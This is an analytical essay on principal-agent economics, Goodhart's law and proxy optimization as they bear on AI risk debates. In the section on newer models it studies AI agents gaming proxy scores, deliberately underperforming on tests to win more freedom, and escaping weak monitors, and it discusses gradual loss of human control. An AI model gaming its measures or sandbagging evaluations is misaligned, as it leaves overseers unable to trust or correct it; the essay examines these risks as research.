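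The distinction between wealth and influence matters to the whole dispute because the sceptics' evidence is about welfare, while Christiano's main worry is about control. Rising incomes and longer lives do not show that people could still change course if they wanted to.

The worry about control has weak points too. Carlier and Davidson are unsure why people should care about their share of influence rather than its total amount, though they suggest that the share matters because resources are finite. The worry also depends on AI systems keeping what they earn. Hanson points out that most of what slaves earned above subsistence went to their owners, and most of the wealth from AI could likewise go to the people who own it. Some systems stop running when a task ends, which makes it hard for them to save. Competition could reduce rents further, since a principal could auction a task among several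 similar AI agents and choose the cheapest.

Hanson replied that fear of richer machines is very old, and that Christiano's essay had seemed instead to be about agents that appear to help people while manipulating them. Carlier and Davidson agree that this was a reasonable reading. A sceptic can also ask how much control people have ever had, since nobody chose the industrial revolution. Hanson has compared humans in a world of far more capable machines to pensioners choosing where to retire, who need the inhabitants to respect their property but do not need to govern the country. Someone who would be content with that has much less to fear from Christiano's scenario than someone who wants humans to keep deciding where society goes.

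### What the models assume

Carlier and Davidson then asked whether the literature covers agents like those in stories about AI risk. They searched extensively and consulted several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that economists could build such models but mostly hadn't, because their questions called for agents with limited abilities.

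Hanson said that such models exist and don't show huge extra rents. When a commenter asked which ones he meant, he offered a search link and three papers. The commenter reported that in all three, either the agent was the less rational party or both were equally limited. This leaves Hanson's claim without an example, though such a model may still exist.

The gap matters because, as Christiano pointed out, the standard models make the principal infinitely smart too. A perfectly rational principal who understands the situation will never accept an arrangement that it expects to leave it worse off than not delegating, just as the queen can always dismiss her adviser. We can use such models to work out how much of the gain from delegation the agent takes, but they rule out by assumption a principal who keeps choosing to delegate and keeps ending up worse off.

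Most models also assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent. Carlier and Davidson raise this problem mainly for a different scenario, in which a single very powerful system causes a sudden catastrophe, but it applies to proxies as well. For example, the officials in Hanoi who offered a bounty on rat tails didn't anticipate that people would farm rats to collect it.

The microeconomist Daniel Garrett discussed the example of an AI system rewarded for reducing carbon dioxide. If the person rewarding it thinks the only method is to capture and store the gas, and does not know of a chemical reaction that would reduce it but indirectly kill everyone, she "could end up providing incentives to kill everyone". Garrett suggested that economists pay this problem little attention because the conclusion follows so immediately from the assumptions. He warned against taking the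 economics literature to mean that such things cannot happen.

The queen's example shows why modest rents offer little reassurance. Suppose her adviser could secure the deal for certain, with no effort, by secretly promising away a province, an option she has never thought of. The adviser would earn the full bonus of 20 coins instead of a rent of 10, a gain of only 10 coins, but the queen would lose the full value of the province.

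Carlier and Davidson doubt that adding unaware principals to the models would help much, because the disagreement is over whether the principal will overlook something disastrous. Yann LeCun, for example, thinks simple terms in an AI system's objective would easily prevent harmful actions. A model cannot be used to test whether he has thought of everything, because whoever writes the model decides what the principal has missed.

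The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong objected to another assumption, that somebody will enforce the contract. Hanson's child ruler reminded him of Edward V of England, who was twelve when his protector took the throne as Richard III and probably had him killed. Armstrong also mentioned the Guangxu Emperor of China, whom the Empress Dowager Cixi put under house arrest, and Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, a ten-year-old king whose chief administrator deposed him after 36 days. Economists mostly study places where institutions punish agents who go too far, but in politics, agents have often betrayed their principals completely when they could get away with it.

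Armstrong's list of deposed child rulers is weak evidence by itself that a gap in ability makes betrayal more likely, since advisers have deposed many adults too. Stronger evidence would show that child rulers lost their thrones more often than adults did. But Armstrong needs only the weaker claim that keeping agency losses modest depends on strong institutions, and his examples support that. If he is right, Hanson's argument relies on corrective mechanisms after all.

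Carlier and Davidson answer that people would quickly stop using AI systems they could not hold to a contract, so contracts should be enforceable wherever people use AI. One reader doubted this, because people might keep using such systems if the benefits outweighed the visible losses or if the worst harm would fall on later generations. A system might also behave well until it was too powerful to stop. In Christiano's scenario, people have little reason to give up whatever is making them richer.

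Hanson dismissed much of this criticism as "generic excuses". He argued that every theory makes assumptions somebody can question, and that no literature can explore every combination of them. Real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, so if the standard models missed a large part of real agency problems, economists would have had good reason to write better ones. He thought it was up to the critics to write those better models.

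He is right that an unrealistic assumption does not show that the conclusion is false. But the losses are modest partly because the models assume a rational, well-informed principal and a reliable court, so it is reasonable to ask what happens without them. Carlier and Davidson claim only that existing results don't transfer easily to AI, and they think new models could help estimate the rents that AI agents might earn.

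### Newer models with AI agents

Economists have since begun to write such models. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, considers firms that each hand computing capacity *A* to an AI agent. The agent spends an amount *b* on an unauthorized task that raises a proxy score, such as passing a test without solving the real problem, and uses the rest for the firm's work. It chooses *b* to maximize

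*m*(*X*) × Π(*A* − *b*) + *f*(*b*)

where Π is the firm's profit and *f*(*b*) is the proxy score. *X* is the total capacity that agents divert across the economy, and *m*(*X*) is the share of profit that people can expect to keep after allowing for a disaster that hits every firm. The more capacity agents divert, the likelier the disaster becomes. The owner knows what the agent values but can't control how it uses the capacity.

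Prices restrain the agents to some extent. When the agents neglect useful work, firms want fewer workers and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful work more profitable at the margin. The agents also value profit, so they have a reason to divert less capacity from useful work. But as a disaster becomes more likely, expected profit falls while the proxy score keeps its value, so diverting capacity becomes more attractive.

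With one set of illustrative numbers, the economy can settle into either of two stable outcomes. Agents have the same preferences in both, but they divert about 3% of capacity in one and about 87% in the other. Under Pinter's formula, the probability of a disaster that destroys 99% of output is roughly 14% in the better outcome and 99% in the worse one.

Extra capacity can even reduce output if each added unit leads agents to divert more than one unit. Losses then do not grow in proportion to the activity, contrary to what Hanson supposed. A firm that adds capacity also ignores the extra risk it creates for everyone else.

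Hanson had asked for concrete models in which an intelligence gap creates large agency problems, and Pinter's model only partly meets that request. More computing capacity is not the same as more intelligence, and Pinter assumes the link between diversion and disaster. In the model, an agent with the wrong goal still diverts nothing if it puts little enough weight on the proxy. Pinter also asked leading AI models for plausible values for its parameters, and their central answers implied a single outcome with relatively little diversion. This result does not favour the pessimists, though it is weak evidence because nobody has measured most of these quantities.

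Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, deal more directly with an agent whose abilities and preferences the principal does not know. They trace the idea of unknown actions to economic work from 1978 and 2015, so economists had not entirely ignored it. In their model, the principal tests the agent and then decides which actions to permit. A capable agent can seem less capable by deliberately doing badly on the test, but a weak agent cannot fake ability.

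In one version, the principal (here, people) wants an action *a* that matches the state of the world *θ*, and loses (*a* − *θ*)² when it does not. The agent prefers *θ* + *β*, where *β* is its bias. If more capable agents are less biased, the principal does as well as if it knew everything about them. It can give more freedom to agents that score well, so capable agents have no reason to hide their ability, and more biased ones can't imitate them. If more capable agents are more biased, the principal would want to restrict the ones that score well, and they would respond by scoring badly. Testing then doesn't help, and the principal can do no better than give every agent the same permissions.

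In this model, the safety of greater capability therefore depends on whether more capable agents tend to be loyal. Hanson's child does well with the cleverest adviser if clever advisers tend to be loyal, but gains nothing from interviewing them if they tend to be disloyal. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) also partly supports Hanson. It finds that a somewhat misaligned agent can be worth using if its abilities create better opportunities, but that those abilities can also lead the principal into worse problems than it would have faced alone.

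Bergemann and colleagues also show that a weak and possibly biased monitor can get a stronger agent to do exactly what people want, if the designer carefully limits the reward schemes the monitor can choose from. But the monitor must be able to observe the stronger agent's bias, perhaps by reading its reasoning. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts problems when agents' ability to optimize grows faster than human oversight, because an agent can then increase the measured reward while the outcome that reward was supposed to measure gets worse.

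None of these models shows whether more capable AI systems will be more or less biased, and none covers the decades over which a society gradually hands over its decisions. *Friend or Foe* (2025), for instance, studies an AI that is either completely aligned or completely misaligned and makes a single decision about which patients to treat. Christiano's scenario involves partly aligned systems making a great many decisions for principals who are mostly pleased with the results.

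## What have human judgment and friction contributed?

Most people who work towards a metric also want other things. A salesperson with a quota may want to go home on time, stay on good terms with customers and keep out of prison. People who worry about AI trained on proxies can therefore answer the sceptics that profit and GDP did limited harm as targets because nobody pursued them fully. On this view, people's tiredness, reluctance and conscience protected the economy before courts or newspapers intervened, and an AI system trained only to raise a number may have none of these. This reply works only if people do hold back and their restraint prevented harm.

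### Why so many jobs pay a fixed wage

Economists long struggled to explain why so many employees earn a fixed wage instead of being paid for results the firm wants, such as sales. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) offered an explanation based on jobs that have several parts. Americans were then debating whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills that appear in tests.

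Suppose a school can measure how well students learn basic skills, but not how well they learn to think. Leaving out the cost of making teachers' income unpredictable, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus per unit of basic skills comes down to

bonus = *B*₁ − *kB*₂

where *B*₁ is the value of one more unit of basic skills and *B*₂ is the value of one more unit of thinking skills. The letter *k* stands for the amount of thinking skills that a teacher gives up to produce one more unit of basic skills. If both skills are worth 1 and *k* is 0.4, the best bonus is 0.6. If *k* is 1, the school should pay no bonus at all, however accurate the test. If practising basic skills makes thinking easier to teach, *k* is negative, and the school should pay even more than the basic skills are worth on their own.

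Their example of a home renovation is starker. A homeowner can easily tell whether a builder finishes on time, but she can't measure how careful and helpful he is. Suppose he will happily work eight hours a day for a fixed wage, doesn't mind how he divides them, and produces value equal to the hours he spends on care multiplied by the hours he spends on speed. If she asks for four of each, the day's work is worth 16 units. If she offers even a small bonus for speed, he spends all eight hours on it, and the value falls to zero. Real jobs are less extreme, because a careless renovation is usually worth something and people don't switch completely between tasks for a few dollars.

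Pay in real firms fits this explanation fairly well. In the fast-food chains that Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss, franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant loses part of its future value, but a salaried manager doesn't, so a strong sales bonus would tempt the manager to neglect it. Some of the friction in large organizations is deliberate, because employers use rules where they can't use bonuses. For example, a bureaucrat on a fixed wage is more likely than a salesperson on commission to be banned from private business during office hours.

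Holmstrom and Milgrom's result depends on people doing some good work without extra pay. They assume that workers enjoy working up to a point, and that teachers will teach some thinking skills without a bonus. If a builder did only what earned him extra money, a homeowner who paid him a fixed wage would get no renovation.

Pay that depends only weakly on results also partly separates a firm's conduct from its owners' interest in profit. Owners keep each extra dollar of profit, but the people who would have to carry out a harmful plan to raise it often earn much the same either way. A clerk on a salary has little to gain from deceiving a customer on the owner's behalf. This protection is partly accidental, since employers choose this kind of pay to protect themselves. The homeowner drops the speed bonus to protect her own kitchen, and she would have less reason to drop it if a rushed job only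 annoyed the neighbours.

Outcome-based training has no exact equivalent of weak performance pay. Halving a worker's bonus makes leisure and pride in the work matter more by comparison, but halving every score an AI system receives leaves the scores in the same order, so the same behaviour still scores highest. A developer who wants the system to pursue the score less aggressively has to weigh the score against something else, such as a penalty for other kinds of harm or for straying too far from the system's earlier behaviour.

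### What a distorted measure costs

Tying pay only weakly to a bad measure limits the damage, but the employer still loses what a better measure would have made possible. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker 1992) shows that pay based on something other than the employer's goal generally falls short of the best possible result, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons 2001) gives a simple model of this kind in which the loss is easy to calculate.

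An agent chooses amounts of two kinds of effort, **a** = (*a*₁, *a*₂). The principal receives a value of **f·a** = *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂, but can measure only **g·a** = *g*₁*a*₁ + *g*₂*a*₂. Effort costs the agent |**a**|²/2, or half of *a*₁² + *a*₂². If the agent receives a share *b* of the measure, the agent does best by choosing **a** = *b***g**. The surplus, which is the value produced minus the cost of the effort, is then

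*b*(**f·g**) − *b*²|**g**|²/2

and it is highest when *b* = **f·g**/|**g**|².

For example, suppose a shop assistant can put effort into selling and into giving sound advice. The two are equally valuable, so **f** = (1, 1), but the till records only sales, so **g** = (1, 0). The formula gives *b* = 1. The assistant puts one unit of effort into selling and none into advice, for a value of 1, a cost of ½ and a surplus of ½. With a perfect measure, the assistant would put one unit into each, for a value of 2, a cost of 1 and a surplus of 1, so measuring only sales halves the surplus.

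The best pay scheme in this example does not use weak incentives. Gibbons points out that the model leaves out competition for the assistant's attention, so selling more doesn't make advising harder. The assistant gives no advice because nobody pays for it and the model includes no other motive.

It is best to tie pay only weakly to a measure when the agent can raise the measure without doing anything useful. The Hanoi rat bounty is an example. Let *a*₁ be the effort a household puts into catching wild rats and *a*₂ the effort it puts into breeding them. Only catching helps the city, so **f** = (1, 0), but both produce tails, so **g** = (1, 1).

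| What the city pays for | Share *b* | Catching | Breeding | Value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tails | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wild rats, if it could tell | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best bounty pays half of what a dead wild rat is worth. If it paid the full value, households would catch twice as many wild rats, but the effort they wasted on breeding would cancel the entire benefit. In this model, paying twice the best rate reduces the surplus to zero, whatever **f** and **g** are. This supports the claim that pursuing a proxy half-heartedly can be safer than pursuing it wholeheartedly, although it does not show how hard people pursued any proxy in the past.

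Gibbons also warns against choosing a measure just because it correlates with the goal. A division's earnings and its parent company's share price may rise and fall together with the business cycle, but a manager paid on earnings can still sacrifice long-term value. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, therefore treats a measure's distortion as separate from its risk.

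Tying pay strongly to a measure can work well when the measure covers nearly the whole job. Gibbons mentions a firm that switched its car windscreen fitters from salaries to pay per windscreen. Output rose, partly because people worked harder and partly because the new scheme attracted workers who did well under it. He adds that few jobs are so narrow and so easy to monitor.

### Supervisors who judge the work

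An employer who can't measure good work may still recognize it. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) describes how firms add a supervisor's opinion to the numbers. Lincoln Electric was famous for paying factory workers by the piece, but in a typical year half of a worker's pay came from a bonus that depended on management's view of the worker's cooperation, innovation and dependability. Investment banks, which can measure a trader's results every day, also paid traders partly on judgment.

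Without human judgment, people find ways to raise the measure without serving the goal. Managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from one year to the next, so they shifted the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services. Sears paid mechanics according to the profit on repairs, and they talked customers into repairs their cars did not need. A good supervisor could have noticed either practice and refused to reward it.

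A subjective bonus requires trust, because a worker can't go to court over a supervisor's opinion. The firm can claim that the work was poor and keep the money. Baker and colleagues show that the firm will pay only if keeping its workers' trust is worth more to it than the bonus. Suppose it owes a worker $1,000, and that trust adds $200 a year to its profit. At a discount rate of 10%, the trust is worth $2,000, so the firm does better to pay.

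Now suppose the firm acquires a better metric and would do nearly as well without its workers' trust. Trust might then add only $50 a year and be worth $500. The firm would gain by breaking its promise, and workers who realized this would not believe the promise. Baker and colleagues find that an objective measure close enough to perfect makes subjective bonuses impossible. In other circumstances, a better metric strengthens those bonuses by making the working relationship more valuable. A better metric can therefore support human judgment or drive it out, though in this model a metric that drives it out has only small faults left.

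Supervisors are also imperfect judges. They tend to rate people generously and to bunch the ratings near the middle, which gives people less reason to work hard. They may also favour their friends. Judgment protects the intended goal only if the supervisor cares about that goal, and a manager whose bonus depends on sales may be pleased with whatever raised sales.

### Managers who care about what nobody can measure

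Employers can also choose people for their values. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, study a manager who divides a firm's resources between profit, which is easy to measure, and "impact", which is not. Impact could mean a cleaner environment, scientific innovation or a strong brand. The manager knows more than the board about where the resources would do most good, and a profit bonus gives him a reason to use that knowledge. But the profit bonus also draws him away from impact, and a bonus for impact would encourage him to improve the impact rating rather than the impact itself.

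Their solution is to hire someone who cares more about impact than the board does. The board can then offer a strong profit bonus, which pulls him back towards the balance it wanted. In the following illustration, the board wants half the resources to go to impact. The profit measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the real result and the impact measure a correlation of only 0.1. With the model's other parameters set to 1, its formulas give these figures:

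| Share the manager would give to impact if left alone | Weight on measured impact in his pay | Weight on measured profit in his pay | Average share that impact receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, like the board | 0.18 | 0.32 | 37% |
| 70%, the best choice for the board | 0.15 | 0.35 | 50% |
| 0%, with pay redesigned for him | 0.27 | 0.23 | 3% |
| 0%, with the pay that suited the 70% manager | 0.15 | 0.35 | −20% |

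If the manager doesn't care about impact, this board sets his profit incentive a third lower than the committed manager's, and impact still receives almost nothing. If the board keeps the committed manager's contract instead, impact's share is negative, which Chaigneau and colleagues suggest reading as a firm that does active harm to raise its profit. In that case the two managers have the same contract and the same metrics, and differ only in whether they care about impact, a preference that isn't in the contract.

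This complicates the sceptics' claim that people have pursued proxies harder and harder. Executives' pay may depend heavily on profit, but if they also care about their staff, their products or their local reputation, the firm will pursue profit less aggressively than the contract suggests. A firm that gives an AI system the same target could be in the position of the board that kept the old contract. That depends on whether training has given the system any concern for what the target omits, which developers can try to instil.

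Chaigneau and colleagues use doctors as an example of missing values. Hospitals can easily count tests and procedures, but it's hard to measure advice that keeps a patient well. If doctors have no particular concern for their patients, paying them by the procedure leads to unnecessary procedures. Chaigneau and colleagues recommend that hospitals hire doctors who care about prevention and build a culture that supports them, and weaken the incentives only if they can't do that.

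The model has limits as a defence of human values. If the board could measure both goals equally well, it would do best with a manager who shared its preferences, and a manager who cares too much about impact wastes money. The model also assumes that the board wants some impact, so it explains why a hospital would want caring doctors but not why a factory's owners would hire someone who cared about people living downwind.

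### Who exposes fraud?

People can also report wrongdoing or refuse to take part in it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and excluded small firms, foreign firms, and cases that were dismissed or settled for less than $3 million. They then read roughly 800 news articles about each remaining case to find out whose actions first led to its exposure. For example, they credited the exposure of Enron to a regional edition of the Wall Street Journal, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower.

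| Who brought the fraud to light | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Financial analysts | 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Regulators outside the financial markets | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Law firms | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

Others, including short sellers, account for the rest. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) refer in a summary of the study to frauds revealed by "external actors", so the percentages seem to omit cases the companies disclosed themselves. They conclude that no single group uncovers most of the fraud. The SEC and the law firms, which are supposed to catch fraud, together found only a tenth of these cases. Employees and industry regulators found more because they come across evidence in their ordinary jobs.

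Employees revealed more of these frauds than any other group, but still only about one in six. Staff may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists, so the true share could be higher. Even so, the figures don't support the idea that workers' consciences were the economy's main defence against fraud.

Exposing fraud also put employees' careers at risk. Employees stayed anonymous in 45% of the cases they exposed. Among those who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Money made a large difference. American law lets people who report fraud against the government keep between 15% and 30% of what it recovers, and the successful claimants in the study received $46.7 million on average. Such claims are most common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there,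 compared with 14% in other industries. It seems that many people know about wrongdoing but won't risk their careers to report it unless they are rewarded.

A large conspiracy is nevertheless hard to keep secret, because only one member has to talk. Suppose each of *n* people has a probability *q* of revealing a fraud in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that it stays secret for *T* years is

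(1 − *q*)ⁿᵀ

If *q* is 0.5%, ten people have about a 78% chance of keeping the secret for five years. A hundred people have about an 8% chance, and five hundred have roughly four chances in a million. Refusals increase the number of people who know. If seven out of ten people would refuse to commit fraud, a manager who needs ten accomplices must approach about 33 people, and the 23 who refuse will know about the plan but have no stake in it.

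Employees are less independent than the formula assumes. They fear the same boss and tend to stay silent when others do. A leak may also achieve little, as at Wells Fargo, which kept its sales quotas despite years of internal complaints. But differences between people still provide some protection, because a manager can't be sure that everyone in a large group will go along. Five hundred copies of one AI system would add much less protection if they shared the same faults.

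### When people comply and when delay does harm

People have done most of the damage that proxies have caused, even though some refused or spoke up. Residents of Hanoi bred rats without being ordered to. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving her students the answers to a state test to improve her own rating. Garages in New York gave easy emissions passes to keep their customers, which was close to taking a bribe. During the Great Leap Forward, local officials kept collecting grain from villages that had too little to eat, because refusing was dangerous.

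Human judgment can make proxy failure worse. Someone who understands the difference between the metric and the goal can protect the goal or game the metric, and their choice depends heavily on what they stand to gain or lose. In Baker and colleagues' model, the worker knows on which days effort will raise the measure more than it raises the firm's real value, and works hardest on those days. The more the gap between these two effects varies from day to day, the weaker the bonus should be.

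An AI system could in principle refuse fraudulent instructions more reliably than a frightened employee. It has no mortgage or career to worry about, so a developer training it to refuse would not have to overcome those particular fears. It would also apply the same standard however busy it was. But the developer would have to anticipate what counts as fraud, and would have to want the system to refuse even when refusing cost customers money.

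Friction can also do harm, because it slows good changes as well as bad ones. Reluctance to change helped keep both Wells Fargo's quotas and leaded petrol in use.

Whether delay helps depends on how much harm it prevents. Suppose a government is considering ten new business practices. Nine would each bring society $1 million a year, and one would do great harm before anyone could stop it. Holding all ten back for a year of study costs $9 million in lost benefits. The delay is worthwhile only if the study is likely to identify the bad practice and the harm is far enough above $9 million to make up for the chance of missing it. Trying all ten is usually better if people can quickly reverse the harm and compensate the victims. Delay is worth far more when the harm is permanent, as it was with leaded petrol.

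## When does optimizing a proxy harder make things worse?

Tiredness and reluctance protected people from proxies only where pursuing those proxies harder would have made things worse. Often it would have helped, since a badly run firm that tries harder to make a profit may simply waste less. Whether extra effort helps depends on what the proxy leaves out and how much harm comes from neglecting it.

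Suppose a country has 100 units of labour to divide between paid work, *x*, which counts towards GDP, and unpaid care for family and friends, *y*, which doesn't. Welfare is √*x* + √*y*, so each extra unit of either helps a little less than the one before. The last column uses another possible formula for welfare, based on natural logarithms.

| Paid work *x* | Care *y* | √*x* + √*y* | ln *x* + ln *y* |
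|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 | 7.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 | 7.4 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | falls without limit |

A government that starts at *x* = 20 and pushes GDP up also raises welfare at first. Beyond *x* = 50, GDP keeps rising while welfare falls, and beyond *x* = 80 people are worse off than when they started. A historian whose data ran only from *x* = 20 to *x* = 40 would see GDP and welfare rise together every year, with no sign that this would change.

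The two formulas rank every division of labour in the same order, because both rise with the product *xy*. (Squaring √*x* + √*y* gives 100 + 2√(*xy*).) With square roots, a country that gives up care altogether still has a welfare of 10, but with logarithms the loss has no limit, as if people could not survive without any care.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimization can break the link between a proxy and a goal. Most of its examples concern wind speeds and school tests, but all four have economic counterparts.

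An investor who buys last year's best-performing fund runs into the regressional form. A fund's return is partly skill and partly luck, so choosing the highest return also selects for luck. If skill and luck vary equally and both follow a bell curve, a fund that beat the average by 10 points probably owed about 5 of them to luck. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure can avoid this. On its own, this effect does little damage. The investor earns less than she hoped, but more than she would from a fund picked at random.

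The extremal form occurs when someone pushes a proxy beyond the range anyone has observed. A factory's records might cover working weeks of 35 to 45 hours, in which every extra hour added about the same output. A manager who relies on those records to justify a 90-hour week will get exhausted workers and spoiled goods. The relationship between hours and output may have been curved all along, with too little data to show it, or it may change at some point. George Dantzig's diet program failed in much the same way when it recommended 500 gallons of vinegar.

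In the causal form, people break the relationship between a proxy and a goal by acting on the proxy. Prosperous cities have many new office towers because the firms there need space. If a government builds towers in a poor city, the city stays poor. Goodhart originally wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". That wording fits the causal form well, although Manheim and Garrabrant say their categories do not match the original discussion exactly.

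The adversarial form involves another party with its own goals, such as the Wells Fargo bankers who met their quotas by opening accounts that customers had not requested. Manheim and Garrabrant call cases caused by an incentive "cobra effects," after a supposed bounty on cobras in colonial India that closely resembles the Hanoi rat bounty. People can also exploit a metric when nobody has offered them a reward for it. A company might repay its loans the day before its reporting period ends and borrow the money again the day after, so that lenders see less debt.

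The extremal form matters most for the track record that sceptics cite, because AI systems may push the same proxies beyond the range that economies have experienced.

### Wide searches and rare errors

Searching among more options can do harm even if nobody cheats and nothing in the world changes. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models optimization, as in the Hanoi example, as increasingly strict selection of the highest proxy scores. The effect on the goal depends on how often the error (the gap between proxy and goal) is enormous.

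A quantity has a heavy tail if extreme values are rare but not negligible. Wealth has a heavy tail because some people own many thousands of times the average, while height has a light tail because nobody is even twice as tall as average.

| Goal | Error | What happens as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | The goal keeps rising |
| Has a best possible value | Moderate (exponential) tail | The goal rises, then levels off |
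| Has a best possible value | Heavy tail | The goal rises, then falls back to what a random choice would give |
| Heavy tail | Heavier tail | The proxy eventually misleads, sometimes only under extremely strict selection |
| Heavy tail | Lighter tail than the goal's | The proxy becomes an excellent guide |

The investor example shows why a heavy tail matters. Suppose one fund in 10,000 has misplaced a decimal point and reports a return far above any real one. If she picks the fund with the highest reported return out of 20, there is about a 0.2% chance that one of them has this error. If software lets her search 100,000 funds, she will almost certainly pick one with the error. The wider search then removes the benefit of choosing, though on average she does no worse than if she had picked at random.

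Choosing funds more strictly by reported return can leave an investor much worse off if the worst funds overstate their returns the most. A fraudulent fund can report any return, so picking the highest reported return will tend to pick frauds. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the error's tail is heaviest for the worst outcomes, stricter selection can make the expected result fall without limit. This can happen even if the error averages zero for both good and bad options.

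El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between proxy and goal, it may be counterproductive to keep a smaller share of the options than √(1/*ρ*² − 1). That limit is about half the options for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Choosing only the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Jones and Klenow's correlation of 0.98 between GDP and welfare would put the limit at roughly the top fifth. The rule applies to GDP only if its errors have a heavy tail, and 13 countries are too few to tell. The rule can also be too cautious when the goal has a heavy tail as well. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example of this in which the proxy starts to mislead only when someone selects about one option in four million.

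Light-tailed errors give the sceptics some support. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* shows that if the goal and the error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, optimizing the proxy harder keeps raising the goal, even when goal and error are correlated. The proxy becomes almost useless for telling the very best options apart, but all of them are good.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that heavy-tailed errors are common in practice where an algorithm changes the people it serves. In a simple simulation, they compared 100,000 versions of a program that recommends content, using a test that underestimated how far users' tastes drift towards whatever they have just seen. The test scores still had a correlation of 0.8 with the real results. But the version with the highest test score, 61,099, achieved only 986 in use, while the best version achieved 56,539. The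 simulation shows how a proxy can look good across all the options and still fail badly on the one someone picks, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not treat it as compelling evidence about real systems.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends testing a proxy under the selection pressure it will face in use. It also stresses that stronger optimization does not always reduce performance.

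### A proxy that leaves something out

In the country that neglects care, the trouble comes from limited labour rather than a rare error, since every unit added to paid work comes out of care. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns this into a general model. In the model, people value many attributes of the world and always want more of each, but limited resources prevent them from maximizing all of them at once. Each attribute also has a floor below which it cannot fall. A designer gives an AI system a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the system keeps changing the world to raise the proxy.

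Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the wellbeing of the community, but their proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Users have limited attention, so as the platform optimizes the proxy, the sum of all four attributes rises at first, levels off, and then drops below its starting point. The same thing eventually happens whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

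Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles anywhere, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could take a little from it and use the resources to raise something the proxy counts. That would increase its score, so the system could not have settled.

This need not be a disaster, since the floor might be tolerable. For ruin, meaning that welfare eventually falls below any level one cares to name, the model needs two more conditions:

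- Moving far enough in any direction must make the world either unattainable or worse than any given level. The technical name for this condition is compactness. Diminishing returns are the usual reason for it, because each further gain in one attribute then becomes less and less worth what it takes from the others.
- At least one omitted attribute must have a floor so low that life becomes terrible before the attribute reaches it.

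When both conditions hold, any fixed proxy that omits such an attribute eventually leads to ruin, regardless of which attributes the designer included or how the system optimizes.

The theorem depends on its assumptions, and two referees questioned them in the reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) posted by NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. One complained that the result relied heavily on the assumption that more of everything is better. Another doubted that a single number could represent human preferences across broad tasks.

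### Which assumptions does the argument need?

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, keeps the model but argues that compactness is the wrong condition because it is too weak. It can hold even when optimizing a proxy increases welfare. In his example, welfare is the sum of happiness *x* and beauty *y*. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them so that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The proxy counts only happiness, so optimizing it fully leaves happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero. Welfare therefore falls from 6 to about 4.25 in a society that started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 in one that started with 2 of each.

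The poorer society gains because it still has unused resources. Nineteenth-century economies may have benefited in a similar way. Where many people lack food and shelter, extra output can be worth more than whatever the pursuit of output neglects. So a proxy could improve life for generations and still be a bad target for a country that is already rich.

Neth argues that compactness is also too strong, because it excludes any measure of welfare that has a worst possible value. Proxies can do harm even when welfare has a lower limit. In the illustration, moving from *x* = 50 to *x* = 100 is a mistake under both formulas, though only one allows unlimited loss.

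The assumption Neth finds essential is that the omitted features matter enough, and he states it in a weaker and a stronger form. Under the weaker form, Minimal Balance, at least one omitted feature is above its floor in the best attainable world. Fully optimizing the proxy then misses the best outcome, although people may still end up better off than they are now. Under the stronger form, Actual Balance, some omitted feature is above its floor today, and every attainable world in which that feature is at its floor is worse than today's. Fully optimizing the proxy is then worse than doing nothing.

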